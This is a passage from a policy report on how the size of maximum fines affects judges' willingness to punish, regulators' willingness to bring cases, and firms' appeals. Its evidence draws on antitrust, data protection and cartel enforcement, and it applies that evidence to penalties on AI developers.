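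To find out why judges punished less often when the fine was larger, Feess and colleagues asked some of them whether they would punish for each possible number of thieves among the twelve violators in the room. With nine thieves, 79% of judges would impose the small fine and 76% the large one. With four thieves, when a missing donation was equally likely to be a theft or an accident, about 53% would impose the small fine and 42% the large one. The larger fine made judges more cautious, as Andreoni's model implies, but this explained only part of the drop in punishment. Judges also expected the larger fine to discourage theft, which made an accident the more likely explanation for missing money.

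When the money could not disappear by accident, 86% of judges punished under the small fine and 83% under the large one, a difference that was not statistically significant. These judges cared much more about the risk of punishing an innocent person than about the size of the fine. That supports Andreoni's explanation over Garoupa's, at least for a fine of €7.20, which few people would find shocking.

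The researchers also asked some violators what they would do for each possible number of punishing judges. If judges had punished as often under the large fine as under the small one, the share taking the money would have fallen from 34% to 12%. Because judges punished less often, it fell only to 27%. By this measure, the judges' reluctance to punish removed about two thirds of the extra deterrence. Violators who made a single unconditional choice, shown in the table, reacted far more strongly to the larger fine. The reason is unclear because Feess and colleagues did not ask them how many judges they expected to punish.

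The experiment reasonably supports the view that larger fines reduce punishment when guilt is uncertain. But a similar experiment by Baumann and Friehe, which Feess and colleagues cite, found no difference in punishment between groups with different sanctions. Neither experiment can show how large the effect would be for a professional judge who has read thousands of pages of evidence and must explain the decision.

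### The 1974 American felony law

The closest thing to a real-world test is the Antitrust Procedures and Penalties Act, an American law of December 1974. It raised the maximum fine for price-fixing to $1 million for companies and $100,000 for individuals, raised the maximum prison term to three years, and made the offence a felony instead of a misdemeanour. According to PYMNTS, a trade publisher, Congress added felony status at the last minute, after the hearings had ended. President Gerald Ford's proposal that October had called for higher fines but had not mentioned prison.

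The economist Edward Snyder compared criminal antitrust cases under the old and new penalties. According to Calkins, Snyder found in an unpublished 1984 paper that the increase had significantly reduced the government's chances of success in contested cases. Snyder (1989), in *New Insights into the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement*, modelled how defendants choose their plea. He found that defendants facing felony penalties pleaded not guilty more often, and that the government had more difficulty obtaining convictions. He returned to the subject in *The Effect of Higher Criminal Penalties on Antitrust Enforcement* (1990).

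These findings fit Andreoni's model, but they also fit other explanations. Calkins pointed out that the government's success rate could have fallen because defendants fought harder, even if juries required the same proof as before. A manager who faces three years in prison will pay for better lawyers and be less willing to plead guilty. Snyder's results on pleas are direct evidence of this change in defendants' behavior, but they don't measure how jurors behaved.

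The mix of cases may have changed as well. Snyder argued that the number of significant price-fixing prosecutions fell partly because the heavier penalties had deterred price-fixing. If so, the remaining conspiracies may have been better hidden or harder to prove, and the government could have won less often even if juries were just as willing to convict. He also thought that significant cases had become harder to detect and prosecute, which helped to explain a fall in related private lawsuits. Deterrence and harder prosecutions would each lead to fewer cases, but only deterrence would mean that enforcement had become stronger.

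A before-and-after comparison also cannot show which part of the Act mattered, because felony status, a longer prison term and a much larger fine all took effect at once for every defendant in the country. A felony record and prison threaten a manager personally in a way that a corporate fine does not, so they may account for most of what Snyder found. The AI laws subject developers to civil or administrative fines, so Snyder's results may overstate how much resistance higher maximum fines in those laws would provoke.

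Other changes overlapped with the Act. *Criminal Antitrust Enforcement*, a history of these prosecutions, records that the government had already brought over 50% more criminal cases in 1970–75 than in the previous five years. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* that a criminal antitrust conviction generally requires proof of intent, which made some cases harder to win whatever the penalty. But the Court's reasoning resembles Andreoni's. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that business conduct is often hard to classify as lawful or unlawful, and that the threat of criminal punishment for honest misjudgements could scare managers away from useful competition.

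In the highway bid-rigging cases that Block and colleagues studied, the conviction rate rose while penalties rose steeply, so convictions need not become rarer when penalties increase. Strong evidence seems to have outweighed any reluctance among juries to convict.

### Antitrust trials since 2012

In 2004 Congress raised the maximum prison term for price-fixing again, from three years to ten. At first glance, the record of later trials strongly suggests that juries became less willing to convict. Tubach, Pletcher and Moen (2024), in *Why Does the Antitrust Division Keep Losing Criminal Trials?*, calculated that 14 of the 27 defendants the Justice Department's Antitrust Division tried between 2012 and 2019 were acquitted. From January 2020 to early 2024 the division tried another 30 defendants in eight cases under the main price-fixing provision. It won one conviction, of a construction-products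 executive accused of rigging bids in North Carolina, which an appeals court reversed.

The largest of these cases concerned chicken prices. The division tried ten poultry executives twice, and neither jury could agree on a verdict. It then dropped the charges against five of them and tried the other five a third time, and the jury acquitted them all.

Most antitrust defendants never go to trial. Counting guilty pleas, the Antitrust Division convicted 92.2% of its defendants between 2012 and 2019, slightly more than the 91.4% for all federal criminal defendants. Law Journal Newsletters (2011) reported a published success rate of about 96% over the previous decade, but a much lower chance of conviction before a jury. Defendants with hopeless cases tend to plead guilty, so cases in which the government's evidence is weak are overrepresented at trial. A low conviction rate at trial is therefore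 poor evidence of how jurors feel about the penalty.

Tubach and colleagues are defence lawyers who represented one of the poultry executives in all three trials. They interviewed more than 30 lawyers, including former prosecutors and defence counsel from all eight cases, and most of the explanations they collected do not concern penalties. Many of the cases used a new theory that companies commit a crime when they agree not to hire each other's workers. Lawyers on both sides said the division had brought charges before it understood the industry, and former prosecutors said it had dropped its practice of requiring at least two witnesses from inside the conspiracy. It had also made leniency less predictable, which discouraged potential witnesses, and had lost many experienced trial lawyers.

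Penalties came up once, when a lawyer recalled that jurors had looked shocked to learn during testimony that a conviction could mean ten years in prison. Another lawyer said that juries dislike convicting in antitrust cases because they see the violations as "technical". That reluctance may matter more for AI developers than the ten-year maximum, since a missing risk report is a highly technical violation.

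The timing is also evidence against the penalty being the main cause, because the maximum stayed at ten years while the government's results at trial went from mediocre to disastrous. A later jury also convicted a defendant who faced the same maximum. In April 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Las Vegas jury had found Eduardo Lopez, a home-healthcare executive, guilty of fixing nurses' wages.

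### Treble damages and narrower rules

Judges who find a penalty too severe can also change the law so that fewer defendants are liable. Calkins studied this in private antitrust suits, where courts must award a winning plaintiff three times its loss. He argued that when a mandatory penalty seems excessive, judges compensate with stricter rules on what counts as a violation or who may sue.

Calkins found mixed evidence on whether treble damages led courts to define antitrust violations more narrowly. He compared the ordinary antitrust laws with the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" but doesn't let private parties claim damages. Courts had let the commission reach somewhat further than the antitrust laws did. Calkins attributed some of the difference to the absence of private damages, but the wording and history of the Act explained much of it, and he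 considered the comparison very modest support for his theory. Treble damages had also widened the law in places, because they made it worthwhile for plaintiffs to try new legal theories. Several broad rulings on boycotts came from such suits.

Calkins found a clearer effect on procedure. Judges had tightened the rules on who could sue and had become more willing to end antitrust cases before trial. In a large sample of private suits, they granted defendants' motions to end the case before trial at least as often as in other kinds of litigation, and increasingly often over time. They did this even though the Supreme Court had urged restraint in complex antitrust cases. Calkins attributed this partly to treble damages.

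Calkins's data don't establish that treble damages make judges more likely to dismiss cases. In his statistical analysis of 1,737 cases, the amount of damages claimed had no significant relationship with whether a judge ended the case early. The economist Richard Schmalensee suggested another test. If the theory is right, judges should dismiss fewer cases of outright price-fixing, because treble damages should trouble them least there, but the data showed no significant difference. Calkins replied that plaintiffs' lawyers often label weaker cases as price-fixing, which would blur any contrast. That is plausible, but it leaves his theory without a clean statistical test.

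Court opinions offer more direct evidence. The classic example in Calkins (2018), *Reflections on Matsushita and 'Equilibrating Tendencies'*, is a 1984 case in which the chemical company Monsanto had dropped a discount dealer after rival dealers complained about that dealer's prices. Agreements between a manufacturer and its dealers to maintain prices were then automatically illegal. The Supreme Court held that complaints followed by a termination were not enough to prove such an agreement, citing exposure to treble damages among its reasons. The dealer kept its verdict because it had other evidence, but later plaintiffs had to meet the higher standard.

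Lande (2018) disputes this reasoning, listing among the "myths" of antitrust damages both the claim that violations really lead to treble damages and the claim that courts should therefore go easy on defendants. If victims seldom recover three times their loss, judges who narrow the rules because of treble damages are responding to a penalty that defendants seldom pay. Hauser, Lee and Krattenmaker (2022), in *Antitrust Reformers Should Consider the Consequences of Mandatory Treble Damages*, urge legislators who want to expand antitrust law to consider how mandatory trebling will interact with the new rules.

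Judges have less room to narrow a harsh law when it is clearly written. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a 1970 American law against organized crime, also lets private plaintiffs recover triple damages. When plaintiffs began using it against ordinary businesses in the 1980s, many trial judges tried to narrow it, but appellate courts overruled their first attempts because Congress's intent was plain. The AI laws leave judges more room because terms such as "systemic risk" and "catastrophic risk" have little case law behind them, and a court that wanted to spare a developer could read them narrowly.

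Judges have less reason to interpret the law narrowly when they can reduce the penalty instead. Calkins contrasts treble damages with punitive damages in ordinary injury cases, where judges and juries decide whether to award any and can fit the amount to the conduct. The European Union's courts can similarly cut a Commission fine without overturning the finding of a breach. A reduced fine affects one developer, whereas a narrow definition of systemic risk would apply to every developer and would also limit the Commission's power to require safety measures when it isn't seeking a fine.

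## Whether regulators bring fewer cases when penalties are very large

If a regulator doesn't open a case because the possible penalty is so large, the firm's chance of a sanction falls before any judge sees the evidence. Agencies rarely publish the cases they chose not to pursue, so most of the evidence on this effect comes from comparing case counts before and after penalties rose. Those counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to the maximum penalty.

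### Reasons for restraint

Firms fight harder when they have more to lose, which makes cases more expensive for the regulator. Lowering the chance of a €9 billion fine by one percentage point saves a developer €90 million on average, so it can justify spending tens of millions on lawyers and experts. With a $1 million maximum, the same reduction is worth $10,000. That difference could decide whether a small body such as the AI Office opens a case. Other costs depend on the firm's size, not the maximum penalty, since a large company has more documents and products to examine.

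An agency may also fear losing in court. Losing a very large case is more embarrassing, and the agency may have to repay the fine, as the Commission did with Intel. The agency can reduce this fear by proposing a smaller fine. But if the judgment narrows the law, the agency also loses future cases, even if the fine was small.

Political and trade pressure depends mainly on how important the firm is and which government defends it. A large fine gives that government grounds for complaint, so the pressure may also grow with the maximum penalty.

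Officials may also worry about harming the firm's customers and workers, depending on how large the fine is relative to what the firm can afford. A turnover-based ceiling is the same share of revenue for every firm, but a fine of 4% of revenue could wipe out a supermarket's annual profit and take only a small part of a software company's. American prosecutors have settled with some large banks instead of charging them because they feared wider damage.

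A regulator can always open a case and impose a moderate fine, even when the maximum is very large. Such a maximum should therefore lead regulators to bring fewer cases only if firms prepare for the largest possible fine anyway, or if the law, official guidelines or public expectations push fines towards the maximum.

### British data protection fines before and after 2018

Until May 2018, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), could fine an organisation at most £500,000. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raised the maximum to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violations after that date. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU, but set the fixed amount at £17.5 million.

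The table shows fines in six financial years. The last column covers fines for unlawful marketing calls, texts and emails, which the same regulator imposes under a separate law. The maximum fine under that law stayed at £500,000 until 2025.

| Year to March | Data protection fines | Total | Marketing fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 23 | about £1.5m | 26 |
| 2019 | 22, all under the old ceiling | over £3m | 23 |
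| 2022 | 4 | £183,000 | not available |
| 2024 | 3 | £13m | 26 |
| 2025 | 2 | £3.8m | 9 |
| 2026 | 8 | £32.4m | not available |

The ICO reported that in the year to March 2018 it fined eleven organisations for serious security failures and eleven charities. Linkomies, in *Busy year for the ICO as it issues 22 fines*, explains that the next year's fines all fell under the old law because investigations take so long. Mishcon de Reya's *ICO has issued only 3 notices of intent to serve GDPR fines* (2019) found that the ICO had issued no GDPR fines in the first eighteen months, while regulators across Europe had issued 124. By about the end of 2024 the ICO had issued 15 GDPR fines, according to the lawyers Allnutt and Maslowska in *Who's afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*. That is fewer than it issued in each of the last two years under the old ceiling.

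In *UK Regulatory Enforcement of Data Protection* (2023), David Erdos, a law professor at Cambridge, compares the four fines of 2021–22 with more than 40,000 complaints. The fines totalled only £183,000 because the ICO had cut a fine on the Cabinet Office, a government department, from £500,000 to £50,000. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, reports that the ICO opened 43 GDPR investigations that year, down from 285 the year before, and that reprimands, which carry no fine, fell from 31 to nine.

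The average expected penalty may have risen even though the number of fines fell. Between the year to March 2019 and the year to March 2024, the number of data protection fines dropped to about a seventh, while the average fine rose about thirtyfold, to more than £4 million. If violations were equally common in both years, the average expected penalty rose about fourfold. But one fine of £12.7 million, on TikTok, made up nearly all of the later total. A company of TikTok's size now has more to fear than before 2018. A small firm could never have paid a multimillion-pound fine, and its chance of receiving any fine had shrunk. Elizabeth Denham, who ran the ICO until 2021, said in 2024 that smaller companies were starting to think "there's no fines coming our way" (Figueiredo, 2024, *EU's huge Big Tech GDPR fines don't pack punch*).

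The best available evidence that the higher maximum penalty mattered comes from comparing data protection fines with marketing fines. In the year to March 2018 the ICO issued 26 fines for unlawful marketing and fined about as many organisations for data protection breaches. Six years later it again issued 26 marketing fines, but only three for data protection. The same regulator and commissioner enforced both laws, and only the data protection law had acquired a higher maximum.

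But data protection enforcement had changed in other ways. The eleven charity fines in the year to March 2018 averaged under £13,000 and inflated that year's count. Marketing cases are also simpler. The law firm CMS reports that a few complaints, sometimes only one, can trigger an investigation. Since 2022 the ICO has been allowed to keep up to £7.5 million a year from its fines to pay for litigation, and Allnutt and Maslowska found that all the money it kept in the first two years came from marketing cases.

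Marketing fines then fell from 26 to nine in the year to March 2025, although their ceiling had not changed. A general shift in the regulator's attitude would explain the drop better than the ceiling does. Data protection fines rose to eight the next year under the same 4% maximum, including £14.47 million for Reddit and £14 million for the outsourcing company Capita, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*. The high ceiling evidently did not stop the ICO from imposing large fines once it chose to.

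### The British Airways and Marriott fines

In July 2019 the ICO announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183.4 million over a cyberattack that had exposed the data of more than 400,000 customers. Fifteen months later it fined the airline £20 million. According to Simmons & Simmons' *British Airways fined £20m over data breach* (2020), the proposed fine was roughly 1.5% of the airline's annual revenue of £12.26 billion. The legal maximum was 4% of revenue, or about £490 million, so the proposed fine was 37% of the maximum and the final fine was 4% of it.

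Simmons & Simmons' *British Airways penalty* shows that the ICO lowered its starting point from £183.4 million to £30 million before it made any allowance for Covid-19, although many people attributed the cut to the pandemic, which had grounded most of the airline's fleet. The ICO had calculated the first figure using an unpublished internal procedure that set fines in bands according to turnover. Among many other objections, the airline argued that the procedure was arbitrary, that the ICO had picked the wrong legal maximum, and that large fines were likely to be counterproductive.

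In the penalty notice, the ICO (2020) rejected most of these objections but confirmed that it had dropped the internal procedure. It still treated turnover as one of several core factors, because a fine that would deter a small business would not deter a company with billions in revenue. It also said that the final fine was well below even the lower GDPR maximum of 2%, so the dispute over the correct maximum no longer mattered.

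The fine against the hotel company Marriott followed the same course. The ICO proposed £99.2 million in 2019 over an attack that compromised the data of about 339 million people. According to Faegre Drinker's *Marriott Cyberattack Fine Reduced as ICO Shifts Penalty Policy* (2020), the ICO calculated the final fine by starting from £28 million, taking off 20% for cooperation and other mitigating factors, and then deducting another £4 million because of the pandemic, which left £18.4 million. The pandemic deduction was about a twentieth of the total cut from the proposed fine. Clifford Chance's *UK Information Commissioner Marriott GDPR penalty* (2020) adds that the ICO also dropped some of the alleged violations after hearing Marriott's arguments.

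Both retreats fit the idea that a high ceiling makes cases harder. The turnover-based maximum encouraged the ICO to calculate fines from turnover, which produced very large proposed fines and gave the companies strong reason to attack the method. The ICO was partly at fault, because it had relied on an unpublished formula under a new law. A week before the British Airways decision, it published draft guidance that still started from turnover. Even after the reduction, the £20 million British Airways fine was forty times the old maximum.

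### What the British regulator feared

John Edwards, who became Information Commissioner in 2022, has been unusually open about his reluctance to impose large fines. In November 2024 he told *The Times* that if he fined Meta €10 billion, the company would not make the changes he wanted and "we would be in court for four, five or six years". This is direct evidence that the prospect of litigation over a large fine influenced a regulator. But the law would have limited the fine to about half that amount, since 4% of Meta's 2023 revenue was roughly €5 billion, and Edwards could have proposed any smaller amount.

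Small fines can also lead to long court fights. The ICO's first GDPR fine was £275,000, against Doorstep Dispensaree, a London pharmacy supplier. A tribunal cut it by about two thirds, and litigation over the rest continued until December 2024, five years after the fine. The ICO's aversion to litigation may therefore be due more to appeals in general than to the size of the maximum penalty.

Allnutt and Maslowska suspect that the ICO prefers targets that will not hire lawyers and appeal. Almost all of the fifteen reprimands they examined went to public bodies. Infosecurity Magazine counted 27 public bodies and four private companies among the organisations that faced GDPR action in 2024. Since 2022 the ICO has had a policy of rarely fining public bodies, because the money would come out of public services. That concern would apply whatever the maximum penalty. After officials leaked data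 that put up to 100,000 Afghans at risk, the ICO took no formal action against the Ministry of Defence.

Erdos doubts that money explains the ICO's restraint, because it has about 1,000 staff and is probably the best-resourced data protection regulator in the world. He blames its internal culture, weak accountability to the people whose data it protects, and a commissioner opposed to using its full powers. He also mentions government pressure on regulators to promote economic growth. None of these causes gets stronger as the maximum penalty rises, although a government that wants growth may object most to large fines.

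Edwards's defence is that other methods work faster. The ICO's *Objective 1* (2026) reports that after the office contacted the UK's 1,000 most-visited websites about tracking cookies, 99% passed its compliance checks, and that Meta moved to asking for consent before targeting advertisements in the UK. The ICO designed the checks and graded the results itself. Still, the cookie campaign is an example of compliance rising with hardly any fines. An AI developer's unpublished safety tests are much harder to check than a website's cookies, which anyone can inspect from outside.

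### One ceiling and many national regulators

Every data protection authority in the EU works under the same 4% ceiling, so the ceiling cannot explain differences in how often they issue fines. *Data Protection Day* (2025), an analysis by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has brought many of the largest complaints, found that 1.3% of cases before these authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The share was 6.84% in Slovakia, 0.26% in Ireland, 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands. Spain's authority, one of the more active, received 15,128 complaints in 2022 and issued 378 fines.

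A low share does not by itself show that a regulator is holding back, since many complaints are minor or unfounded. But the highest national share is more than two hundred times the lowest, a very wide range for authorities applying the same law.

The authorities also use the ceiling in very different ways. According to PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report*, Slovakia's authority issued 542 fines in 2025, averaging under €900. Germany's authorities issued 499, worth €48 million in total, and France's issued 84, worth €487 million. A maximum of €20 million or more therefore does not prevent a regulator from fining hundreds of small offenders modest amounts.

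Funding does not explain much of the difference either. According to noyb, the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. In 2023 it spent almost €37 million and imposed €1.98 million in fines.

Ireland has the hardest job, because most of the large American technology companies have their European headquarters there, so its Data Protection Commission is their lead authority. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated in its *2023 DPA report* (2023) that 87% of the cross-border complaints sent to Ireland concerned just eight such companies. The Commission ended 83% of cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution", an agreement between the complainant and the company without a full investigation. In 2025 the share was still 78%, judging by the figures in McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

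Large companies also face the highest ceilings in absolute terms, so Ireland's record cannot be used to separate the effect of the ceiling from that of company size. But France's authority regularly fines large technology companies under other privacy rules.

### When other European regulators overruled Ireland

In cross-border cases, the lead authority must send its draft decision to the other national authorities. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities sit, makes a binding decision. The Board has used this power several times to make Ireland's regulator impose larger fines than it had planned.

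| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear information for users (2021) | €30–50m | €225m |
| Facebook, legal basis for targeted advertising (2023) | €28–36m | €210m |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (2023) | none | €1.2bn |

In the transfers case, the Irish commission thought an order to stop the transfers was enough. The Board instructed it to add a fine, with a starting point between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum. Ireland then imposed €1.2 billion, about 27% of a ceiling of roughly €4.4 billion. Because the Board based the starting point on the legal maximum, the high ceiling directly raised the penalty. The two Meta disputes that began with noyb's complaints, together with a companion case against Instagram, produced almost €1.6 billion in fines, and noyb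 argues that Ireland's total would be small without them.

Ireland had to investigate Meta and defend the decision in the Irish courts, while the authorities that pushed for larger fines did not. The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* reports that the companies challenged 13 of the 15 decisions it covers, leaving nearly all the money uncollected. A regulator that pays for the litigation may well weigh a large fine differently from one that doesn't. The Irish commission may also have disagreed with the Board about the law, since its drafts found fewer violations in some of these cases.

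The AI Act has no equivalent of the Board for fines on frontier AI developers. If the AI Office is as cautious as the Irish regulator, national authorities will not be able to make it impose a larger fine, and the Court of Justice can increase a fine only after the Commission has imposed one.

### The Commission's fines on Apple, Meta, Google and X

The Commission fined four large American technology companies in 2025. In April it fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million for making European users either accept personalised advertising or pay. Both fines were under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms and caps fines at 10% of worldwide turnover. In September it fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law for favouring its own advertising services. In December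 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly over its paid "verified" badges.

| Company | Fine | Approximate ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | €500m | €36bn | 1.4% |
| Meta | €200m | €15bn | 1.3% |
| Google | €2.95bn | €32bn | 9% |
| X | €120m | not public | possibly most of it |

The first three ceilings are 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, converted at that year's average exchange rate. X is private and publishes no accounts. Its ceiling is 6% of turnover, so a €120 million fine is lawful only if the relevant turnover is at least €2 billion. Outside estimates of X's revenue are not far above that, so the fine would be near the maximum unless the Commission also counted revenue from Elon Musk's other companies.

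The way the Commission calculates fines would produce small shares for Apple and Meta even without any restraint. In competition cases it starts from the firm's sales connected to the violation in Europe, multiplies them by a percentage and by the number of years, and uses the 10% only as a cap. A company with huge revenue from other sales will usually be fined far less than the cap. The Apple and Meta violations were also short, since the relevant duties had applied only since March 2024. But the Commission's €4.34 billion fine on Google in 2018, over the Android operating system, was about 44% of the cap at the time.

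Trade pressure is another explanation. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries that impose what it called unfair fines on American companies. Reuters reported the next month that the Commission was planning modest fines for Apple and Meta, partly to avoid provoking him, though the news agency's sources also cited the short duration of the violations. In early September the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly held up the Google decision. The Commission announced the fine days later, and Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation.

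The pressure may have delayed or reduced these fines, but it did not stop them, and it did not grow in proportion to their size. The fine on X was the smallest of the four, yet senior American officials denounced it as an attack on American companies and free speech. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. This suggests that American officials care at least as much about which company the Commission is punishing, and for what, as about the size of the penalty. A lower maximum penalty would probably not spare the AI Office a similar conflict if it fined an American developer.

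Companies can also challenge a turnover-based maximum in court before the regulator imposes any fine. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Biometric Update's *Meta challenges UK Online Safety Act fines tied to global revenue* describes Meta's High Court case against Ofcom's method of calculating fees and penalties, which Meta considers disproportionate. The regulator has to spend time and money defending the maximum, which it would hardly need to do if the maximum were low.

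### The fall in American cartel cases

American criminal antitrust enforcement is the best-known example of filings falling while penalties rose. *The United States Department of Justice Antitrust Division's Cartel Enforcement* (Connor, 2008) found that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division filed 49% fewer criminal cartel cases a year in 2004–06 than in 1995–99. The division charged 68 companies a year in the early 1990s and about 20 a year in 2004–07. Over roughly the same period, the average fine on a convicted company rose from $0.5 million to $36.8 million.

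A decline in the number of cartels is an unlikely explanation. Authorities around the world discovered about six international cartels a year in 1990–95 and about 33 a year in 2004–07. Connor also surveyed 21 studies of the share of secret cartels that authorities catch. Nearly all put it between 10% and 20%, and he saw no convincing sign that it had risen much since the 1960s.

Connor's main explanation is that the division moved from small local cases to international cartels. In the early 1990s it brought many cases over rigged bids for local construction work. International cartel cases involve foreign companies, documents in other languages and coordination with other governments. After the attacks of September 2001, the FBI also moved investigators from white-collar crime to terrorism. The division's inflation-adjusted budget stopped growing after 2002. Connor also suggests that the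 division may have shifted its priorities towards mergers or longer prison sentences for individuals.

The division opened almost 100 formal price-fixing investigations a year between 1990 and 2007, with no clear trend, but the average number of pending grand jury investigations rose from 88 in the late 1990s to 126 in 2005–07. This suggests a shortage of staff to finish cartel cases more than a reluctance to start them.

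Larger penalties could still have contributed to the shortage by giving companies reason to hire the best lawyers and contest every point. Connor thinks the division may have had enough resources to investigate large companies but rarely enough to take them to trial. It seldom took them to trial, and it won 99% of its criminal price-fixing cases after 1994. An agency that avoids risky cases would be expected to have such a high success rate, but strong evidence and guilty pleas could also explain it.

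A higher maximum fine may also have contributed to the fall in cartel filings. Congress raised the statutory maximum for companies from $1 million to $10 million in 1990, and filings fell most steeply between the first and second halves of that decade. The increase to $100 million in 2004 came too late to matter much, because it applied only to later violations and most cases filed by 2006 would have concerned earlier conduct. Connor attributes part of the growth in fines to the higher limits. Fines also grew because prosecutors began in 1995 to use an existing rule that allows fines of up to twice the gain or loss. The statutory maximum, the use of that rule and the kind of case all changed within a few years, so it is not possible to tell from the cartel figures how much the higher maximum contributed to the fall.

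The effect of staffing is clearer in the 1980s. *Changes in Antitrust Enforcement Policies and Activities* (1990), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, records that the division's staff fell from 883 to 468 between 1980 and 1989, and the investigations it opened fell from 377 a year to 220. The cuts fell mainly on mergers and other civil matters, while the division filed record numbers of criminal cases. If heavy penalties had been the main deterrent to prosecutors, the division would have cut back on criminal cases first, because those carried prison terms.

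### How to isolate the effect of the ceiling

A recent change to the British marketing rules allows a good test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised their maximum fine from £500,000 to the GDPR level of £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, and left the data protection maximum unchanged. The number of possible cases seems steady, since the public sent the ICO 48,395 online reports of unwanted calls and texts in the year to March 2026, close to the 49,494 of the year before. If a high maximum makes regulators bring fewer cases, the ICO should now open fewer marketing cases per report, especially against large companies, and data protection cases should not fall similarly. The comparison needs several years of data, because even before the change marketing fines had dropped to nine a year.

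The AI Act creates a sharper contrast between similar firms. For a prohibited practice, a medium-sized company with €49 million in revenue faces a maximum fine of about €3.4 million, while one that has just outgrown that category faces €35 million. The two firms would have similar legal budgets and political influence. If national authorities acted on complaints about the smaller firm noticeably more often, the difference in maximum fines would be the most likely reason. However, there may never be enough complaints about prohibited practices to make this comparison.

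Agencies' internal records could settle the question more directly. When the GAO examined the Antitrust Division, it interviewed all nine people who had led it since 1972. An auditor with similar access to the AI Office could look for cases that staff recommended closing even though they believed they could prove a violation, and read their reasons. The most informative cases would be those in which staff had considered a smaller fine but still expected the developer to fight as hard as it would against the 3% maximum.

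## How penalty size affects appeals, delay and collection

A firm that successfully challenges a penalty pays less, and even a hopeless challenge may delay payment for years. Because firms fight harder when they have more to lose, a higher maximum could raise the penalties regulators impose much more than the amount they collect.

### When it pays to contest

A firm that cares only about money will contest a penalty when

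*pR* + *D* > *L*.

Here *p* is the chance of success, *R* is the reduction the firm would win, *D* is the value of paying later, and *L* is the legal cost.

The table applies the formula to a fine of €100,000 and a fine of €100 million. In both examples, the firm has a 30% chance of getting its fine halved, pays nothing during the four years the case takes, and can earn 5% a year on the money. These figures are invented, except for the four years, which is about how long EU cartel appeals take.

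| | Fine of €100,000 | Fine of €100m |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reduction (*pR*) | €15,000 | €15m |
| Value of delay (*D*) | €15,000 | €15m |
| Legal cost (*L*) | €50,000 | €5m |
| Result of contesting | loses €20,000 | gains €25m |

The large fine is a thousand times the small one but costs only a hundred times as much to fight, so the firm facing the large fine goes to court while the other firm pays.

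Delay matters most when the firm has a weak case. Suppose the chance of halving the €100 million fine is only 5%. The expected reduction is €2.5 million, half the legal cost, so a firm that has to pay before it appeals should accept the fine. If the firm can keep the money for four years, the delay alone is worth more than €17 million, so it would contest the fine even with no chance of winning.

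Delay can be worth more to a firm than the interest on the unpaid penalty. The firm may be able to keep selling a product that the regulator has ordered it to change, or hold off customers' claims for damages. Where the law punishes repeat offenders more heavily, it may also benefit from keeping a clean record for longer.

The formula does not include the maximum penalty because a firm already knows what it has been asked to pay when it decides whether to appeal. A higher maximum leads to more appeals only if regulators impose larger penalties under it. Doorstep Dispensaree fought a small fine for five years, which suggests that some firms also have reasons to appeal that the formula leaves out.

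### Appeals against EU cartel fines

The best evidence on who appeals comes from European cartel cases. *The Appeals Process* (Hüschelrath and Smuda, 2014) covers 467 firm groups that the European Commission punished for taking part in 88 cartels between 2000 and 2012. A firm group consists of companies under common ownership that are jointly liable for a fine.

Half of the groups appealed, and 47% of those won a reduction. Appellants waited an average of 49 months for a final judgment, and the longest wait was 81 months. The average reduction was €8.4 million across all 234 appellants, or about €18 million among those that succeeded.

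Hüschelrath and Smuda estimated that each extra €1 million of fine raised a group's chance of appealing by about 0.25 percentage points, after allowing for other differences between groups. If the same rate holds for bigger differences, a group with a fine €100 million higher would be about 25 points more likely to appeal. They also cite an earlier study of European antitrust decisions, by Carree, Günster and Schinkel, which found that higher fines went with more appeals.

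But the appeals did not cancel out the larger fines. The Commission had fined the 467 groups an average of €31 million each, so the reductions removed about 13% of the total. In successful appeals, each extra €1 million of fine was associated with only about €63,000 more in reductions. By the break-even test, fines raised tenfold would have to lose more than nine tenths of their value on appeal before firms had less to fear than before, and the reductions here were far smaller.

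Among the 272 groups for which Hüschelrath and Smuda had financial data, a group with 100,000 more employees was also about 16 percentage points less likely to appeal against the same fine. They suggest that large companies can absorb a fine more easily, or want the bad publicity to end. Groups with less ready cash were more likely to appeal. Firms therefore seem to respond partly to how heavy a fine is relative to their resources. If so, a turnover-based ceiling would provoke less resistance from the largest companies than one would expect from the sums involved, because the fine grows with the firm's ability to pay.

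Repeat offenders were about 31 percentage points more likely to appeal than first-time offenders, perhaps because they knew the procedure or thought the surcharge for a second offence was excessive. Companies that had reported the cartel to win leniency were much less likely to appeal.

Courts reduced the fine for nearly half of the groups that appealed, which suggests that many appeals had merit. A high appeal rate is therefore not necessarily a failure of enforcement. About a third of the successful appeals rested on substantive grounds, such as the Commission's findings about the cartel, and another 38% rested on errors in calculating the fine. Larger fines make such errors more expensive for firms, so firms have more reason to appeal and courts correct more of the errors.

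### Clearer rules on calculating fines

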